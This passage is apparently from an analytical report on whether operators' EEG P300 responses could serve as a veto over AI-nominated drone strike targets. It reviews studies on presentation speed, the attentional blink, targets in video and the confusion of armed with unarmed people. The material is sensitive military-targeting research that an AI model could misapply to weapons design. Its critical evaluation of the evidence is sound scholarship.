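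The experiment used a separate classifier for each speed, so the computer could adjust to the way the brain response changed. A veto calibrated at five pictures a second and then run at ten would lack that adjustment. The experiment also cannot separate the three effects of speed. In the fastest band, images lasted 150 milliseconds on average, so a search target was more likely to appear within half a second of another. Some of the fall in AUC may therefore come from the attentional blink.

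A much bigger jump in speed had a clearer effect in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), *A Cascade xDAWN EEGNet Structure for Unified Visual-evoked Related Potential Detection*. The researchers fed EEG through the xDAWN spatial filter and then into EEGNet, the small neural network from the previous section. The recordings came from 16 adults who counted boats and star shapes in streams of other objects, at 5 pictures a second in one session and 20 in another. Average recall, also called balanced accuracy, was 0.81 at 5 pictures a second and 0.65 at 20. Guessing among the three kinds of object would give 0.33, so the system lost about a third of its advantage over guessing at the higher speed.

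The two sessions are similar enough to compare, because they used the same people, objects and electrodes. But the slow session always came first, so tiredness or practice may have changed the result. Each stream lasted about 40 seconds at either speed and contained at most four search targets. The fast streams held four times as many pictures, so search targets were rarer in them. The researchers also chose the stopping point of training that gave the best score on the same data they reported, which inflates both figures. Neither figure can be compared with those of Lees and colleagues, because these are average recall over three classes and theirs are AUC.

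Better filtering did little to recover the loss. At 5 pictures a second, adding the xDAWN filter raised EEGNet's score from 0.78 to 0.81. At 20 pictures a second, one of the filter settings the researchers tried improved the score slightly, and the others lowered it.

### The attentional blink

People are good at finding one target in a fast stream but much worse at finding two. The review *Visual attention* describes nearly perfect detection of a single target letter even when each letter appears for 10 milliseconds, with 90 milliseconds between letters.

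Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell (1992), in *Temporary suppression of visual processing in an RSVP task*, had volunteers identify one letter in a stream and then say whether another had appeared after it. In a later paper, they explain that the first letter was white among black ones and the second was a black X. Volunteers often missed the X if it came between about 180 and 450 milliseconds after the white letter. They detected it accurately if it came later or immediately after the white letter. This attentional blink disappeared when a short blank interval followed the white letter, so it depends partly on the letters that follow.

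Later work gives different limits. *Visual attention* puts the blink at 200 to 600 milliseconds after the first target, while *Target-Target Perceptual Similarity Within the Attentional Blink* gives 200 to 500 and reports that it also occurs with faces and scenes. The exact timing may depend on the experiment. FORRT's *Temporary suppression of visual processing in an RSVP task*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, classifies a 2020 attempt to reproduce the 1992 result as mixed. That attempt found a blink of similar size and length, but with different timing and different results for a target that came immediately after the first.

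Craston and colleagues recorded brain activity while people watched streams of a little over nine items a second, with two letters hidden among digits. They analysed data from 18 people. In one condition, the second letter came 318 milliseconds after the first. People failed to report it in 702 (45%) of the 1,565 trials where they identified the first letter and the recording was clean. In the period when the second letter's P300 should appear, the average response was 3.4 microvolts when people reported the letter and 0.7 microvolts when they missed it.

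The attentional blink is a problem for a veto that is supposed to catch what the operator overlooks. According to *Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception*, the brain processes missed items quite extensively, but they do not reach the final stage of conscious perception. The operator's brain may therefore hold some trace of a missed ambulance. But the P300 belongs to the late stage of processing that the blink disrupts, so a detector that relies on it will tend to miss the ambulance too.

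The San Diego classifier often detected planes that volunteers had failed to report. But each burst contained at most one plane, so no earlier plane could have caused an attentional blink, and the result may not apply to targets that appear in quick succession.

Psychologists disagree about why the blink happens. One explanation is that the two items share a limited supply of attention, and a viewer misses the later one when the first takes too much. Craston and colleagues instead favour the view that the brain stores items in working memory one at a time, and the later item fades while it waits. If the sharing account were right and the size of the P300 reflected attention, the first letter should produce a larger P300 when people miss the later one. Instead, the P300 averaged 6.5 microvolts when they missed the later letter and 7.3 when they reported it, and the difference was not statistically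 significant. A computer running a veto therefore probably can't use the size of the first response to tell whether the operator has just missed something.

Even a search target that the operator notices may be harder to detect from brain signals if it closely follows another. Dell'Acqua, Dux and colleagues (2015), in *The Attentional Blink Impairs Detection and Delays Encoding of Visual Information*, tested 40 students with letters in streams of digits shown at 12 items a second. They placed the last letter at the end of the stream, where nothing could mask it, and analysed only the trials in which people reported every letter. The main part of the P300 was still smaller and later when the last letter came 252 milliseconds after an earlier one than when the gap was 756 milliseconds. These results conflict with the xDAWN equation in the previous section, which uses the same response for every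 search target.

### A convoy at ten pictures a second

Suppose the AI nominates all ten vehicles in a convoy, and the operator checks for wrong nominations by viewing one picture of each at ten a second, the speed at which Li and colleagues showed their drone pictures. The operator notices that vehicle 1 is an ambulance. The table shows what is likely to happen if another ambulance is further back.

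| Position of the other ambulance | Time after vehicle 1 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 2 | 100 ms | Operator usually notices it, but its response merges with the first |
| Vehicles 3, 4 and 5 | 200, 300 and 400 ms | Inside the blink, so the operator often misses it |
| Vehicles 6 and 7 | 500 and 600 ms | Past the blink by the 1992 figures, but within or at the edge of later estimates |
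| Vehicles 8, 9 and 10 | 700 to 900 ms | Past the blink that vehicle 1 caused |

Vehicle 2 benefits from the exception for an item that follows immediately. However, Craston and colleagues found that two letters in immediate succession produced one joint P300, averaging 8.5 microvolts, compared with 7.0 for the first letter when the other came much later. People also more often mixed up the order of the letters or missed the first one. In the convoy, the computer would receive one response for two ambulances. If it took only one off the list, the attack on the other could go ahead.

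Noticing both ambulances would also make the operator more likely to miss a third. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people saw two letters in a row and then, after a gap, a third. Their attentional blink for the third letter was much larger when they had reported both of the first two than when they had reported only one.

The table shows which ambulances the operator might miss. In Craston and colleagues' experiment, people still reported more than half of the letters that came 318 milliseconds after the first. The blink might also be milder in a convoy than in a stream of unrelated objects. Experiments have shown that it weakens when an item between the two targets resembles what the viewer is looking for, and a military truck may look somewhat like an ambulance.

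Shuffling the pictures would separate those of vehicles that travel together, but it could not guarantee a safe gap between wrong nominations. The software can't space them out because it can't identify which nominations are wrong. *Spatio-Temporal Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification in Rapid Serial Visual Presentation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw streams of 45 infrared pictures at five a second, with two to four search targets at random positions. If every position is equally likely, about 9% of the streams with two search targets will have them 200 or 400 milliseconds apart. With four search targets, about 45% of the streams will contain at least one pair that close.

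### The cost of slowing down

The blink lasts for a certain time however many pictures are shown, so fewer pictures fall within it when the stream is slower. The next table uses the 1992 window of 180 to 450 milliseconds and leaves out breaks.

| Pictures a second | Pictures a minute | Time for forty pictures | Later pictures inside the blink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,200 | 2 seconds | 6 |
| 10 | 600 | 4 seconds | 3 |
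| 5 | 300 | 8 seconds | 2 |
| 4 | 240 | 10 seconds | 1 |
| 2 | 120 | 20 seconds | 0 |

The table includes the next picture whenever it falls inside the window. The experiments that found the exception for the item right after a target mostly used items about 100 milliseconds apart, so the exception may not apply to a picture that comes 200 milliseconds later. But slower streams also reduce masking, which should weaken the blink.

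Lees and colleagues' results suggest that much of the loss can be recovered without showing images very slowly. Images in their three bands lasted 150, 250 and 350 milliseconds on average, or 400, 240 and 171 images a minute. Moving from the fastest band to the middle one cuts the rate by 40%, and moving from the middle band to the slowest cuts it by almost another 30%, with no significant gain in AUC. With only 15 people, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but around four images a second looks like a reasonable compromise for searches as easy as theirs.

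Whether speed is worth the loss depends on the job. Suppose that going from five pictures a second to ten lowers the AUC from 0.90 to 0.80, and that one picture in a hundred shows a search target. By the rough conversion in the previous section, with false alarms held at 10%, the hit rate falls from 70% to 46%. The detector still finds more search targets a minute in the faster stream, about 2.8 out of six compared with 2.1 out of three, so an analyst sorting an archive might well prefer it. Under a veto, the same change raises the share of wrong nominations that get through from 30% to 54%.

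An operator could also use the extra time to show the forty pictures twice. Two passes at ten a second, each in a different random order, take eight seconds, the same as one pass at five a second. If two of the forty are wrong nominations, the chance that they fall 200 to 400 milliseconds apart is about 14% in any one pass at ten a second and 2% in both passes, compared with about 10% in a single pass at five a second. The repeat would therefore protect better against the blink, but the next picture would still mask each one after only a tenth of a second.

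## Moving scenes and targets that appear gradually

The operator in the drone case sees cropped still pictures that each appear all at once, but the drone films continuously. If the operator watched the video itself, the farm trailer might start as a few pale pixels beyond a row of trees and take several seconds to become recognizable as an object with wheels. The computer needs the instant when one still picture replaces another as its marker, and the trailer's gradual appearance provides no such instant.

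### Why the start time matters

If the P300 arrives later than usual, the classifier's largest weights fall on the wrong part of the recording. A simplified model gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that the response is a bell-shaped wave of width $w$ (its standard deviation in time) and that the classifier's weights have the same shape, centred on the usual delay. When the response comes $d$ milliseconds earlier or later than usual, its contribution to the score shrinks to

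$$\frac{s(d)}{s(0)}=e^{-d^{2}/4w^{2}}$$

With a width of 100 milliseconds, a response keeps 78% of its score if it comes 100 milliseconds late, 37% at 200 milliseconds, and only 11% at 300. Real brain responses have more complicated shapes, but the P300 is a slow wave of roughly this width. If the operator notices the trailer a third of a second later than the computer assumes, the score may hardly rise.

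A constant delay does little harm because calibration shifts the weights to match, but calibration cannot correct for a delay that varies from one object to the next. Varying delays also make the calibration less accurate, because the computer learns from an average of responses that don't line up. In the same model, if the delays have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the peak of the average falls to $w/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$ of its true height, which is 45% when $\sigma$ is 200 milliseconds.

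### The P300 as a decision in progress

In one influential account of the P300, the voltage rises as the brain gathers evidence about what the viewer is looking at and peaks at about the time the viewer reaches a decision, so the delay should vary. O'Connell and colleagues supported this account in 2012 with an experiment in which people watched a continuous pattern for gradual changes in contrast. A positive voltage built up as the evidence accumulated and peaked around the time people responded. Twomey and colleagues argued in 2015 that the classic P300 behaves the same way, building up to a threshold.

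This is partly good news for a veto, because it means that a P300 doesn't require a sudden onset. An object that emerges slowly should still produce one, but at a time that is harder to predict. Suppose that the viewer decides at time $T$, when the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$\int_{0}^{T}v(t)\,dt=\theta$$

Here $v(t)$ is the rate at which evidence arrives, with time in seconds. For an object that appears suddenly, let the rate be 1 from the start. Suppose the threshold varies between 0.2 and 0.4 because people are sometimes more cautious or less attentive. The decision then takes between 200 and 400 milliseconds.

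If the same object instead emerges over two seconds, so that $v(t)$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, the decision takes between 894 and 1,265 milliseconds. That is roughly 800 milliseconds later than before, and the range has grown from 200 to 371 milliseconds. Differences in how quickly objects emerge add to the spread. With a threshold of 0.3, the decision takes 1.1 seconds for an object that emerges over two seconds and 1.5 seconds for one that emerges over four. The numbers are invented, but any model in which weak evidence adds up slowly will give later and more variable decisions.

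The brain's response to a target may build gradually at first, then end in an abrupt step. Marti and Dehaene (2017), in *Discrete and continuous mechanisms of temporal selection in rapid visual streams*, recorded the brain's magnetic fields while people looked for a target in a fast stream of pictures. From about 150 milliseconds, the responses to several pictures around the target gradually grew stronger. At around 350 milliseconds, only the pictures that people later reported produced a further, all-or-none response. If the late response is also all-or-none in video, a trailer that the operator has only half recognised may produce no signal for the detector to find.

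### Continuous, flashed and rapid sequences compared

In *Comparing Neural Correlates of Visual Target Detection in Serial Visual Presentations*, Luo and Sajda (2009) compared continuous scenes with separate pictures. Volunteers looked for targets in three kinds of sequence. In the continuous sequences, each frame closely resembled the one before, as in everyday vision. In RSVP, successive pictures were unrelated. The third kind presented the pictures as flashes.

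People took longer to react to targets in the continuous sequences than in the flashed or RSVP sequences. The number of misses, however, differed between RSVP and both of the others. This suggests that sudden onsets speed up reactions, while misses depend on something else, perhaps how similar successive pictures are.

To compare the brain responses, Luo and Sajda used mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

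$$I(X;C)=\sum_{c}\int p(x,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}\,dx$$

Here $X$ is the EEG at a given moment and $C$ is the kind of picture, target or distractor. The result is zero if the EEG is unrelated to the kind of picture, and it can't exceed one bit when there are only two kinds. It peaked twice after each picture. The later peak came 30 to 40 milliseconds sooner in the flashed and RSVP sequences than in the continuous ones. Its duration also differed between the flashed and RSVP sequences.

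Luo and Sajda also looked for coupling between the front of the brain and the parietal area, towards the back. They found it in the flashed and RSVP sequences but found no significant coupling in the continuous ones. They relate these results to how strongly a picture engages attention, how evidence accumulates and how people hold a picture in short-term visual memory.

The shift of 30 to 40 milliseconds would matter little to a detector. In the bell-curve model above, a 35-millisecond shift lowers the score by about 3%, and recalibrating on continuous sequences would remove that loss. The missing coupling could be a more serious sign that people process continuous scenes differently. But it might also come from variable timing, because coupling measured at a fixed delay will appear weaker when the delay changes from target to target.

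Luo and Sajda could line up the EEG with the targets because they knew when each target appeared. Someone analysing live drone footage would not know this.

### Finding vehicles in drone footage

A Chinese group has studied this problem using real footage. *Asynchronous Video Target Detection Based on Single-Trial EEG Signals* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2020) identifies two difficulties: the computer isn't told when the target appears, and the time people take to detect it varies. A later paper, *P3-MSDA* (Song, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), describes the experiment in more detail. Several of its researchers work at an engineering university of the Chinese military. Thirty-four volunteers watched 200 clips filmed by a drone flying along a wide street. Each clip lasted 4 to 10 seconds, and half of them contained a single vehicle. After each clip, the volunteer pressed a key to report whether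 there had been a vehicle.

The 2020 method deals with the timing problem by alignment. It compares each recording with a template of a typical response and shifts the recording in time until the two differ as little as possible:

$$\hat{\tau}_i=\arg\min_{\tau}\sum_{t}\bigl(x_i(t+\tau)-m(t)\bigr)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the recording, $m$ is the template and $\hat{\tau}_i$ is the best shift. The computer repeats the process to improve the template. In live tests, Song and colleagues found that alignment reduced false alarms, and that their version produced a third fewer than existing alignment methods at the same hit rate. They also report that new users could start without training if the classifier had learned from more than ten other people.

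Alignment makes false alarms more likely, because the computer picks the best match even when there is no response to find. If pure noise has a 10% chance of passing the threshold at any one position, trying five independent positions and keeping the best match raises that chance to 41%. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but would also miss some real responses.

*SAST-GCN* (2022) reports a mean accuracy of 90.55% on the same recordings. The researchers trained a neural network on data from 33 of the 34 people and tested it on the remaining person, repeating this for each person. The lowest accuracy for any one person was 86.30%, so the network worked reasonably well for everyone without personal calibration.

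However, the researchers had prepared the data using information a live system wouldn't have. For each clip with a vehicle, they took the 1.5 seconds after the vehicle appeared and aligned the response within that period. They left out clips that the volunteer had answered wrongly and took the comparison periods only from clips without a vehicle. There were 4 to 4.5 comparison periods for every vehicle period, so a program that never reported a vehicle would have been right 80% to 82% of the time.

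The number of false alarms also depends on how often the computer makes a decision. *A Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface Framework for Enhancing Group Detection Performance*, which uses the same drone-video task, puts the total length of the clips at about 28 minutes. At one decision a second, the computer would make 1,680 decisions, 100 of them as a vehicle came into view. If it were 90.55% accurate both when a vehicle appeared and when none did, it would find 91 of the vehicles and raise about 149 false alarms. Assuming that accuracy is optimistic, because it was measured on periods with known start times.

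The drone recordings also varied greatly between people. When the 2021 researchers sorted the volunteers by the strength and pattern of the P300 across the scalp, 15 of the 34 fell into the weakest group. The groups are relative, so those 15 people may still have had usable responses. But the classifier worked worse on people with weaker responses, even when it was trained on recordings from people with strong ones.

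Song and colleagues also describe a strong negative wave after the P300 in their video recordings, at around 500 milliseconds in one passage and 700 in another. A classifier trained on responses to still pictures may therefore be tuned to the wrong shape as well as the wrong time. In the *SAST-GCN* experiments, the network did best with a full second of brain activity. Using only the period from 250 to 520 milliseconds lowered its F-score, a measure that combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are correct, by about 8 percentage points. Using either of the other two parts of the second alone lowered it further.

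The collaborative framework shows the same video to several people at once and combines their EEG to compensate for weak individual responses. This might help, but people watching the same clip may still notice the vehicle at different moments. Combining their signals at a fixed time would then blur the response, just as averaging one person's variable responses does.

### When the camera moves

In the drone footage, the whole scene moved as the drone flew. *Influence of Video Dynamics on EEG-based Single-Trial Video Target Surveillance System* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used simulated surveillance cameras, some of which stayed still. South Korea's Agency for Defense Development funded the research. The team wanted EEG to support image-recognition software in military surveillance, where the software has few pictures of enemy soldiers to learn from.

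The videos showed a mountain forest in which soldiers, deer and wild boar suddenly appeared for one second at a time. Four people watched the videos to provide training data, and nine others took part in live tests. The computer received the EEG continuously, with no marker for when a soldier or an animal appeared, and had to classify it as "nothing", "soldier" or "animal".

Five of the nine watched a video without camera rotation or changes in the weather. Their mean F-score, averaged over the three possible answers, was 0.65 out of 1, with individual scores from 0.52 to 0.76. The other four watched a video in which the cameras regularly turned to another site for three seconds, and fog or rain set in. Their mean score was 0.13. In another version of that video, a red box marked each soldier or animal when it appeared, and the mean score was 0.10.

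Those last two scores are worse than they may look. "Nothing" was the right answer for 87.5% of the second video, and a program that always gave that answer would score about 0.3 by the team's definition of the F-score. If the researchers scored the whole video this way, the classifier must have misread most of the ordinary footage.

Kwak and colleagues found that many of the electrodes most important to the classifier were over areas they associate with passively watching a scene. They suggest that the camera's turns and the changing weather produced brain responses that the classifier learned instead of the response to a target. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The camera movement and the weather changed together, different people watched the two videos, and the targets appeared at different times and places.

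The better result also came from objects that appeared suddenly. Kwak and colleagues had removed the start marker from the recording, but the event itself still began abruptly. Their 0.65 is therefore not a valid estimate for a trailer that slowly emerges from behind trees.

The version with red boxes is particularly relevant to a veto because software that nominates objects in a video would probably mark them on the screen, and the time when a marker appears could serve as the missing start time. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues described earlier, the computer analysed the EEG around the moment when the AI's marker appeared. A similar approach could be possible in air traffic control, where software can record exactly when it adds a new plane to the screen. *Evaluation of Single-Trial Classification to Control a Visual ERP-BCI* (Fernández-Rodríguez, Ron-Angevin and colleagues, 2023)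 investigated whether EEG could detect that a controller had noticed a new plane.

In Kwak and colleagues' test, the detector scored poorly with or without the boxes. Three of the four people scored lower with them and one scored higher, but at such low scores the difference means little. Even in a better system, the marker would show when the object drew the operator's attention, which could be well before the operator recognised it. A sudden red box may also produce a brain response whatever is inside it.

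### A film playing in the background

A moving background can cause trouble even when the search target appears suddenly at a known time. In *Evaluation of video background and stimulus transparency in a visual ERP-based BCI*, Fernández-Rodríguez, Velasco-Álvarez and colleagues (2026) showed 12 people a stream of ten pictograms (simple symbols, such as one for water). Each pictogram appeared in the middle of the screen for 180 milliseconds, with a 100-millisecond gap before the next. The volunteers counted how often one chosen pictogram appeared, and a computer later tried to identify it from their EEG. The background was plain white in one condition and a film scene with sound in the other.

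This was a selection task, in which the computer had to identify one of ten pictograms. The volunteers tried to ignore the film and didn't search it for anything. The computer combined the EEG from several showings of each pictogram, which made its task easier than single-trial detection.

With the white background, the computer chose the right pictogram 81.67% of the time after two showings of each, but with the film it needed four showings to reach 79.44%. Since one pass through the ten pictograms took 2.8 seconds, the time needed for about 80% accuracy rose from 5.6 to 11.2 seconds. The gap narrowed with more showings, and after ten, accuracy was 97.5% with the white background and 94.72% with the film.

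The film also delayed the P300. Volunteers detected only slightly fewer of the chosen pictograms with the film (95%) than with the white background (96.8%), so missed pictograms probably explain only part of the loss. Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that the film also made the task more demanding, and that its changing light, colours and movement added variation to the EEG. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the soundtrack.

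They also cite two earlier experiments that help explain the result. Kim and colleagues found that a background video impaired a system with four symbols in the corners of the screen. Pitt and colleagues found no significant difference between a plain white background and a complex, motionless one. Movement therefore seems to do more harm than clutter, although the three experiments used different displays. For the drone case, this is a reason to show nominated objects on a plain screen instead of over the live video.

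### Camouflaged and hidden objects

Some objects give weak evidence however long they stay in view. In the US Army experiment described earlier, small or half-hidden soldiers produced lower scores and later responses. *EEG-Based Target Detection Using an RSVP Paradigm* (Lian, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) studied this more systematically by making targets harder to see in five steps. Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues report that, in that study, the P300 was smaller and peaked later when the contrast was lowest.

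The pictogram study also tested visibility, with 12 different volunteers and a film playing throughout. Pictograms at about a third of full opacity worked as well as solid ones, with 92.78% accuracy in both cases after ten showings. At about a ninth of full opacity, accuracy fell to 89.17%, and people noticed 92.3% of the chosen pictograms instead of about 95%. Unlike Lian and colleagues' targets, the faintest pictograms didn't produce a smaller P300 or a later peak, but the P300 took longer to die away.

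Neither experiment is a good substitute for looking for a camouflaged vehicle from the air, because a pale pictogram is still a familiar shape in a known place. Shi and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Low-Quality Video Target Detection Based on EEG Signal Using Eye Movement Alignment* by making videos that imitated drone footage in bad weather or difficult terrain. The targets were camouflaged, incomplete, partly covered, blurred or small.

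Shi and colleagues point out that the earlier video studies used clear, eye-catching targets. They expect those methods to fail on poor footage because people have to search for longer. They also doubt that template alignment works reliably on single responses, which are so weak that the computer may match the template to noise. They instead use eye movements to decide which part of the EEG to analyse, and report an average accuracy of 84.56%.

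This accuracy is encouraging because the targets resembled the objects a veto would have to deal with, but it applies to periods that eye movements helped to select. If the operator never looks at a camouflaged ambulance, the eye movements may not trigger an EEG analysis at that moment. The method can help to time a response only to something the operator has already found.

### Timing the response from the eyes

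When people search a scene, their eyes jump from place to place and pause briefly at each one. EEG analysis can start from these pauses, called fixations, instead of from the sudden appearance of a picture. *Combining EEG and Eye Tracking*, by Winslow, Carpenter and colleagues, applies this idea to visual search.

The pauses follow one another quickly, so the brain responses overlap, as they do in RSVP. *Deconvolution* can separate them. It treats the recording as a sum, like the formula for overlapping responses in the previous section, but gives each kind of event its own typical response. The computer finds the responses that, added together, best reproduce the whole recording.

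*Mapping neural activity during naturalistic visual and memory search* (2026) used this method on brain recordings from people searching for objects. The model included fixations on targets, jumps between fixations, each fixation's position in the sequence, and button presses. There was a significant response from about 200 to 450 milliseconds after people's eyes landed on a target, and it was most widespread at 370 milliseconds. So the response, measured from the moment the eyes land, falls in a window similar to the one for still pictures. But these were averages across people, and a response that appears in an average may still be hard to detect when an operator looks at the trailer just once.

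Eye tracking would also help narrow down which object the operator had noticed. RSVP shows one picture at a time, but a video may show several nominated objects at once, so a brain response might reveal only that the operator had noticed something.

Both uses of eye tracking have limits. The operator may look at the trailer long before it is clear enough to recognise, and the P300 will then again come at an unpredictable time. People can also notice something in their peripheral vision. When they follow a moving vehicle, their eyes move smoothly with it, so there may be no new fixation when they realise what it is.

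### Motion that helps and motion that hurts

Motion can also make a search target easier to find. In *An advantage for detecting dynamic targets in natural scenes*, Vuong, Hof and colleagues laid films of targets over films of distractors and varied how visible the targets were and whether there was any movement. Across four experiments, people were better at detecting moving targets. The experiments measured what people noticed and did not use EEG, but they are relevant here because a detector can't pick up a response to a target the viewer has missed.

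Won and colleagues built an EEG system for spelling in which the letters of an RSVP stream moved instead of staying still. The moving letters produced an earlier and larger P300, and the computer identified the chosen letters more accurately. The computer still had a recorded time for each letter's appearance, from which it could measure the brain response.

These experiments suggest that motion helps when it belongs to the object and the picture still begins at a known moment. Background or camera motion tends to hurt, because it produces brain activity unrelated to the object. Smooth motion that brings an object slowly into view is also a problem, because it makes the time of recognition uncertain. For example, a vehicle driving out from behind a barn may catch the operator's attention because it moves, but without giving the computer a clear time from which to look for the response.

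One design that follows from this is a series of short clips, each starting abruptly and showing one nominated object against a steady background. Software could keep the object centred to remove most of the drone's own movement. The operator would see how the object moved, and the computer would have a start time for every clip. Nobody appears to have tested such a display as a veto. It would also be slower, since the forty objects in the drone case would take 40 seconds as one-second clips instead of eight seconds as still pictures.

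If the system uses still pictures instead, it needs a way to choose a frame from the video. A frame from too early might show only a few pixels of the trailer, and the operator would have little chance of recognising it. The frame in which the AI is most confident would usually be clearer, but it could also come from the moment when the trailer looks most like a rocket launcher, which is when the operator is most likely to make the same mistake as the AI.

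## Whether the signal can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one

Even a perfect detector would show only which of the forty pictures had caught the operator's attention, not whether anyone may lawfully attack the object in it. This difficulty does not arise in most of the experiments described so far, because the viewers looked for a kind of object they could recognize by sight, such as a plane or a person, among pictures of other things.

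### What the P300 carries

The P300 depends on the viewer's task, so the same object can evoke one in some searches and not in others. In the infrared experiment in *Spatio-Temporal Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification in Rapid Serial Visual Presentation*, viewers searched for one of five kinds of object, named on the screen, so a helicopter could be a target in one block and background in the next.

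Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one search can work on another. This makes calibration easier, but it also means that the part of the response common to both searches holds little information about what the viewer saw. In The National Interest's *The U.S. Army Wants to Merge AI and the Human Brain*, Army researcher John Touryan says that people naturally identify things that are "mission or task relevant" and that the Army wants to know whether it can measure this.

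The P300 also does not show where in the picture the relevant thing was or why it mattered. If one of the forty pictures showed a truck with a red cross on its roof and a child standing beside it, the operator might react to the truck, the cross or the child, and the P300 would not show which.

Other brain activity carries some information about what a person is looking at. Marti and Dehaene trained classifiers on brain responses from a separate task and applied them to fast streams of pictures. In 15 people, they could decode a picture's category from 90 to 520 milliseconds after it appeared, but the results were barely better than chance from about 270 milliseconds, just before the P300 usually begins. A computer could look for the category in the earlier activity, but image-recognition software can already get it from the picture.

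### Armed and unarmed people

The experiment closest to a distinction that matters in war comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017), in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, suspected that many detectors might respond to anything rare rather than specifically to search targets. Their example is someone who is looking for deer in forest pictures and comes across an elk.

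Eighteen people volunteered, and the analysis used data from 17. They watched scenes of a simulated desert city at two pictures a second. In the first condition, about one picture in twenty showed an armed person, and the rest showed only scenery. In the second, about one picture in sixteen showed an armed person, and about the same proportion showed an unarmed person. The volunteers pressed a button as quickly as they could when they saw an armed person and kept a silent count.

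The conditions were favourable for detection. The people in the pictures always appeared near the centre, never in windows or partly hidden by trees or buildings. At least two pictures of plain scenery followed each picture of a person, to avoid the attentional blink.

Even so, the unarmed people made the task harder. The average error rate for armed people, measured by button presses, more than doubled. The median reaction time rose from 515 to 603 milliseconds. The researchers also calculated

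$$d'=Z(H)-Z(F)$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $Z$ converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. A higher $d'$ means that the volunteers separated search targets from other pictures more successfully. Its median fell from 4.25 to 3.49. If misses and false presses were equally common, that would correspond to an increase in errors from about 2% to 4%.

The brain responses to armed and unarmed people overlapped much more. Between 400 and 800 milliseconds, the voltage at one electrode averaged 13.7 microvolts for armed people in the first condition and −0.4 for scenery. In the second condition, the response to unarmed people was between the responses to armed people and scenery. These averages include only pictures that the volunteers handled correctly, so unarmed people evoked a clear response even when the volunteers correctly did not press the button.

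The responses to armed and unarmed people were similar from 200 to 400 milliseconds but differed from 400 to 600. Marathe and colleagues suggest that the earlier part reflects attention turning to anything new, and the later part reflects selecting search targets or suppressing other pictures. The signal therefore holds some information about whether a person is armed, but that information comes late and is mixed with a response to both armed and unarmed people.

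The researchers then classified single responses, using the xDAWN filter and a linear discriminant. In the first condition, the AUC was above 0.97 and the classifier misclassified fewer than 10% of either kind of picture. In the second, it misclassified 38.84% of the pictures of unarmed people. Because unarmed people appeared in only one picture in sixteen, these mistakes add 2.4 percentage points to the total error rate, so an overall accuracy figure would largely hide them.

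Koecke cites this experiment as evidence that people make mistakes in RSVP tasks. Koecke says the participants had to engage only lawful targets, meaning people with guns, and spare people without guns, and that their median error rates were between 5% and 12%. Koecke describes the pictures correctly, but the instructions were to press a button for an armed person and had nothing to do with lawfulness. The text of the Army report does not give the 5% to 12% range. Koecke may have read it from the report's charts, which plot button errors and classifier errors separately. *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance* (Marathe, Ries and colleagues, 2015) describes the button errors from the same experiment in the same words as the Army report, also without those figures.

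The gun in Koecke's Mode B fires on the brain signal, so the classifier's errors matter more there than the volunteers' button presses. A 39% error rate for unarmed people is stronger evidence against Mode B than the range Koecke cites.

### Confident mistakes

A natural remedy is to act only on clear responses. Marathe and colleagues measured confidence by how far a score $s$ lay from the threshold $\kappa$:

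$$c=\begin{cases}\dfrac{s-\kappa}{s_{\max}-\kappa} & \text{if } s>\kappa\\[2ex]\dfrac{s-\kappa}{s_{\min}-\kappa} & \text{if } s\le\kappa\end{cases}$$

Here $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores in the training data. Confidence is 0 at the threshold and 1 at either extreme. It averaged 0.58 for scenery, 0.44 for armed people and 0.31 for unarmed people.

As the researchers excluded more low-confidence responses, errors on armed people and scenery fell to nearly zero, but errors on unarmed people stayed high at every level of confidence. This is probably because the score measures how closely a response resembles the usual response to a search target. An unarmed person who strongly attracts the viewer's attention can produce a response that looks like a very clear detection of an armed person.

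Filtering would still reduce the number of unarmed people whom the computer flags with high confidence, because fewer of their pictures pass the filter. But among the pictures that do pass, high confidence does little to protect against this kind of mistake.

Marathe and colleagues also simulated a system in which a person labels the low-confidence pictures by hand. Labelling the least certain 20% reduced the overall error in detecting search targets by 36%. To bring the error rate for unarmed people down to 20%, the person had to label about 30% of the pictures. Labelling them at one second each would add 60% to the total time. In the drone case, where the pictures go by faster, the person would label twelve pictures, and the check would take 20 seconds instead of eight. The simulation also assumed that a person with unlimited time never makes a mistake. As alternatives, the researchers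 suggest showing the uncertain pictures again, sending them to someone else or using image-recognition software.

Different instructions might have given a better result. The volunteers looked for people with weapons, so they may have learned to react first to any person. Marathe and colleagues note that the responses might have been different if the instructions had mentioned only weapons. In an earlier study with simple shapes, rare but irrelevant items produced much the same response as the background.

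The AI has classified all forty objects in the drone case as military vehicles, so telling them apart is more like separating armed from unarmed people than finding people in empty streets. If the operator is looking for real enemy vehicles, the farm trailer corresponds to an unarmed person, and a brain response to it would let the attack go ahead. If the operator is looking for objects the AI nominated by mistake, a real launcher that looks slightly odd could trigger the detector and stop a legitimate attack. The 39% figure doesn't apply directly to either search, partly because some of the response to unarmed people may have been due to their rarity in the experiment.

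### Simpler tasks and finer categories

Koecke contrasts the Army experiment with a 2013 study by Touryan and colleagues, in which people did well because they only had to spot whether a combatant was in the picture. Ries and colleagues, including Touryan, report results for a task of this kind, in which people searched for armed soldiers in video-game scenes. The mean AUC was 0.93 for 12 people shown two pictures a second and 0.875 for 13 people shown five a second.

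They also built the task into a simulated vehicle patrol. After each search, the computer showed the volunteer the three pictures with the highest EEG scores. The brain signal only shortened the list, and the volunteer made the final choice by looking again.

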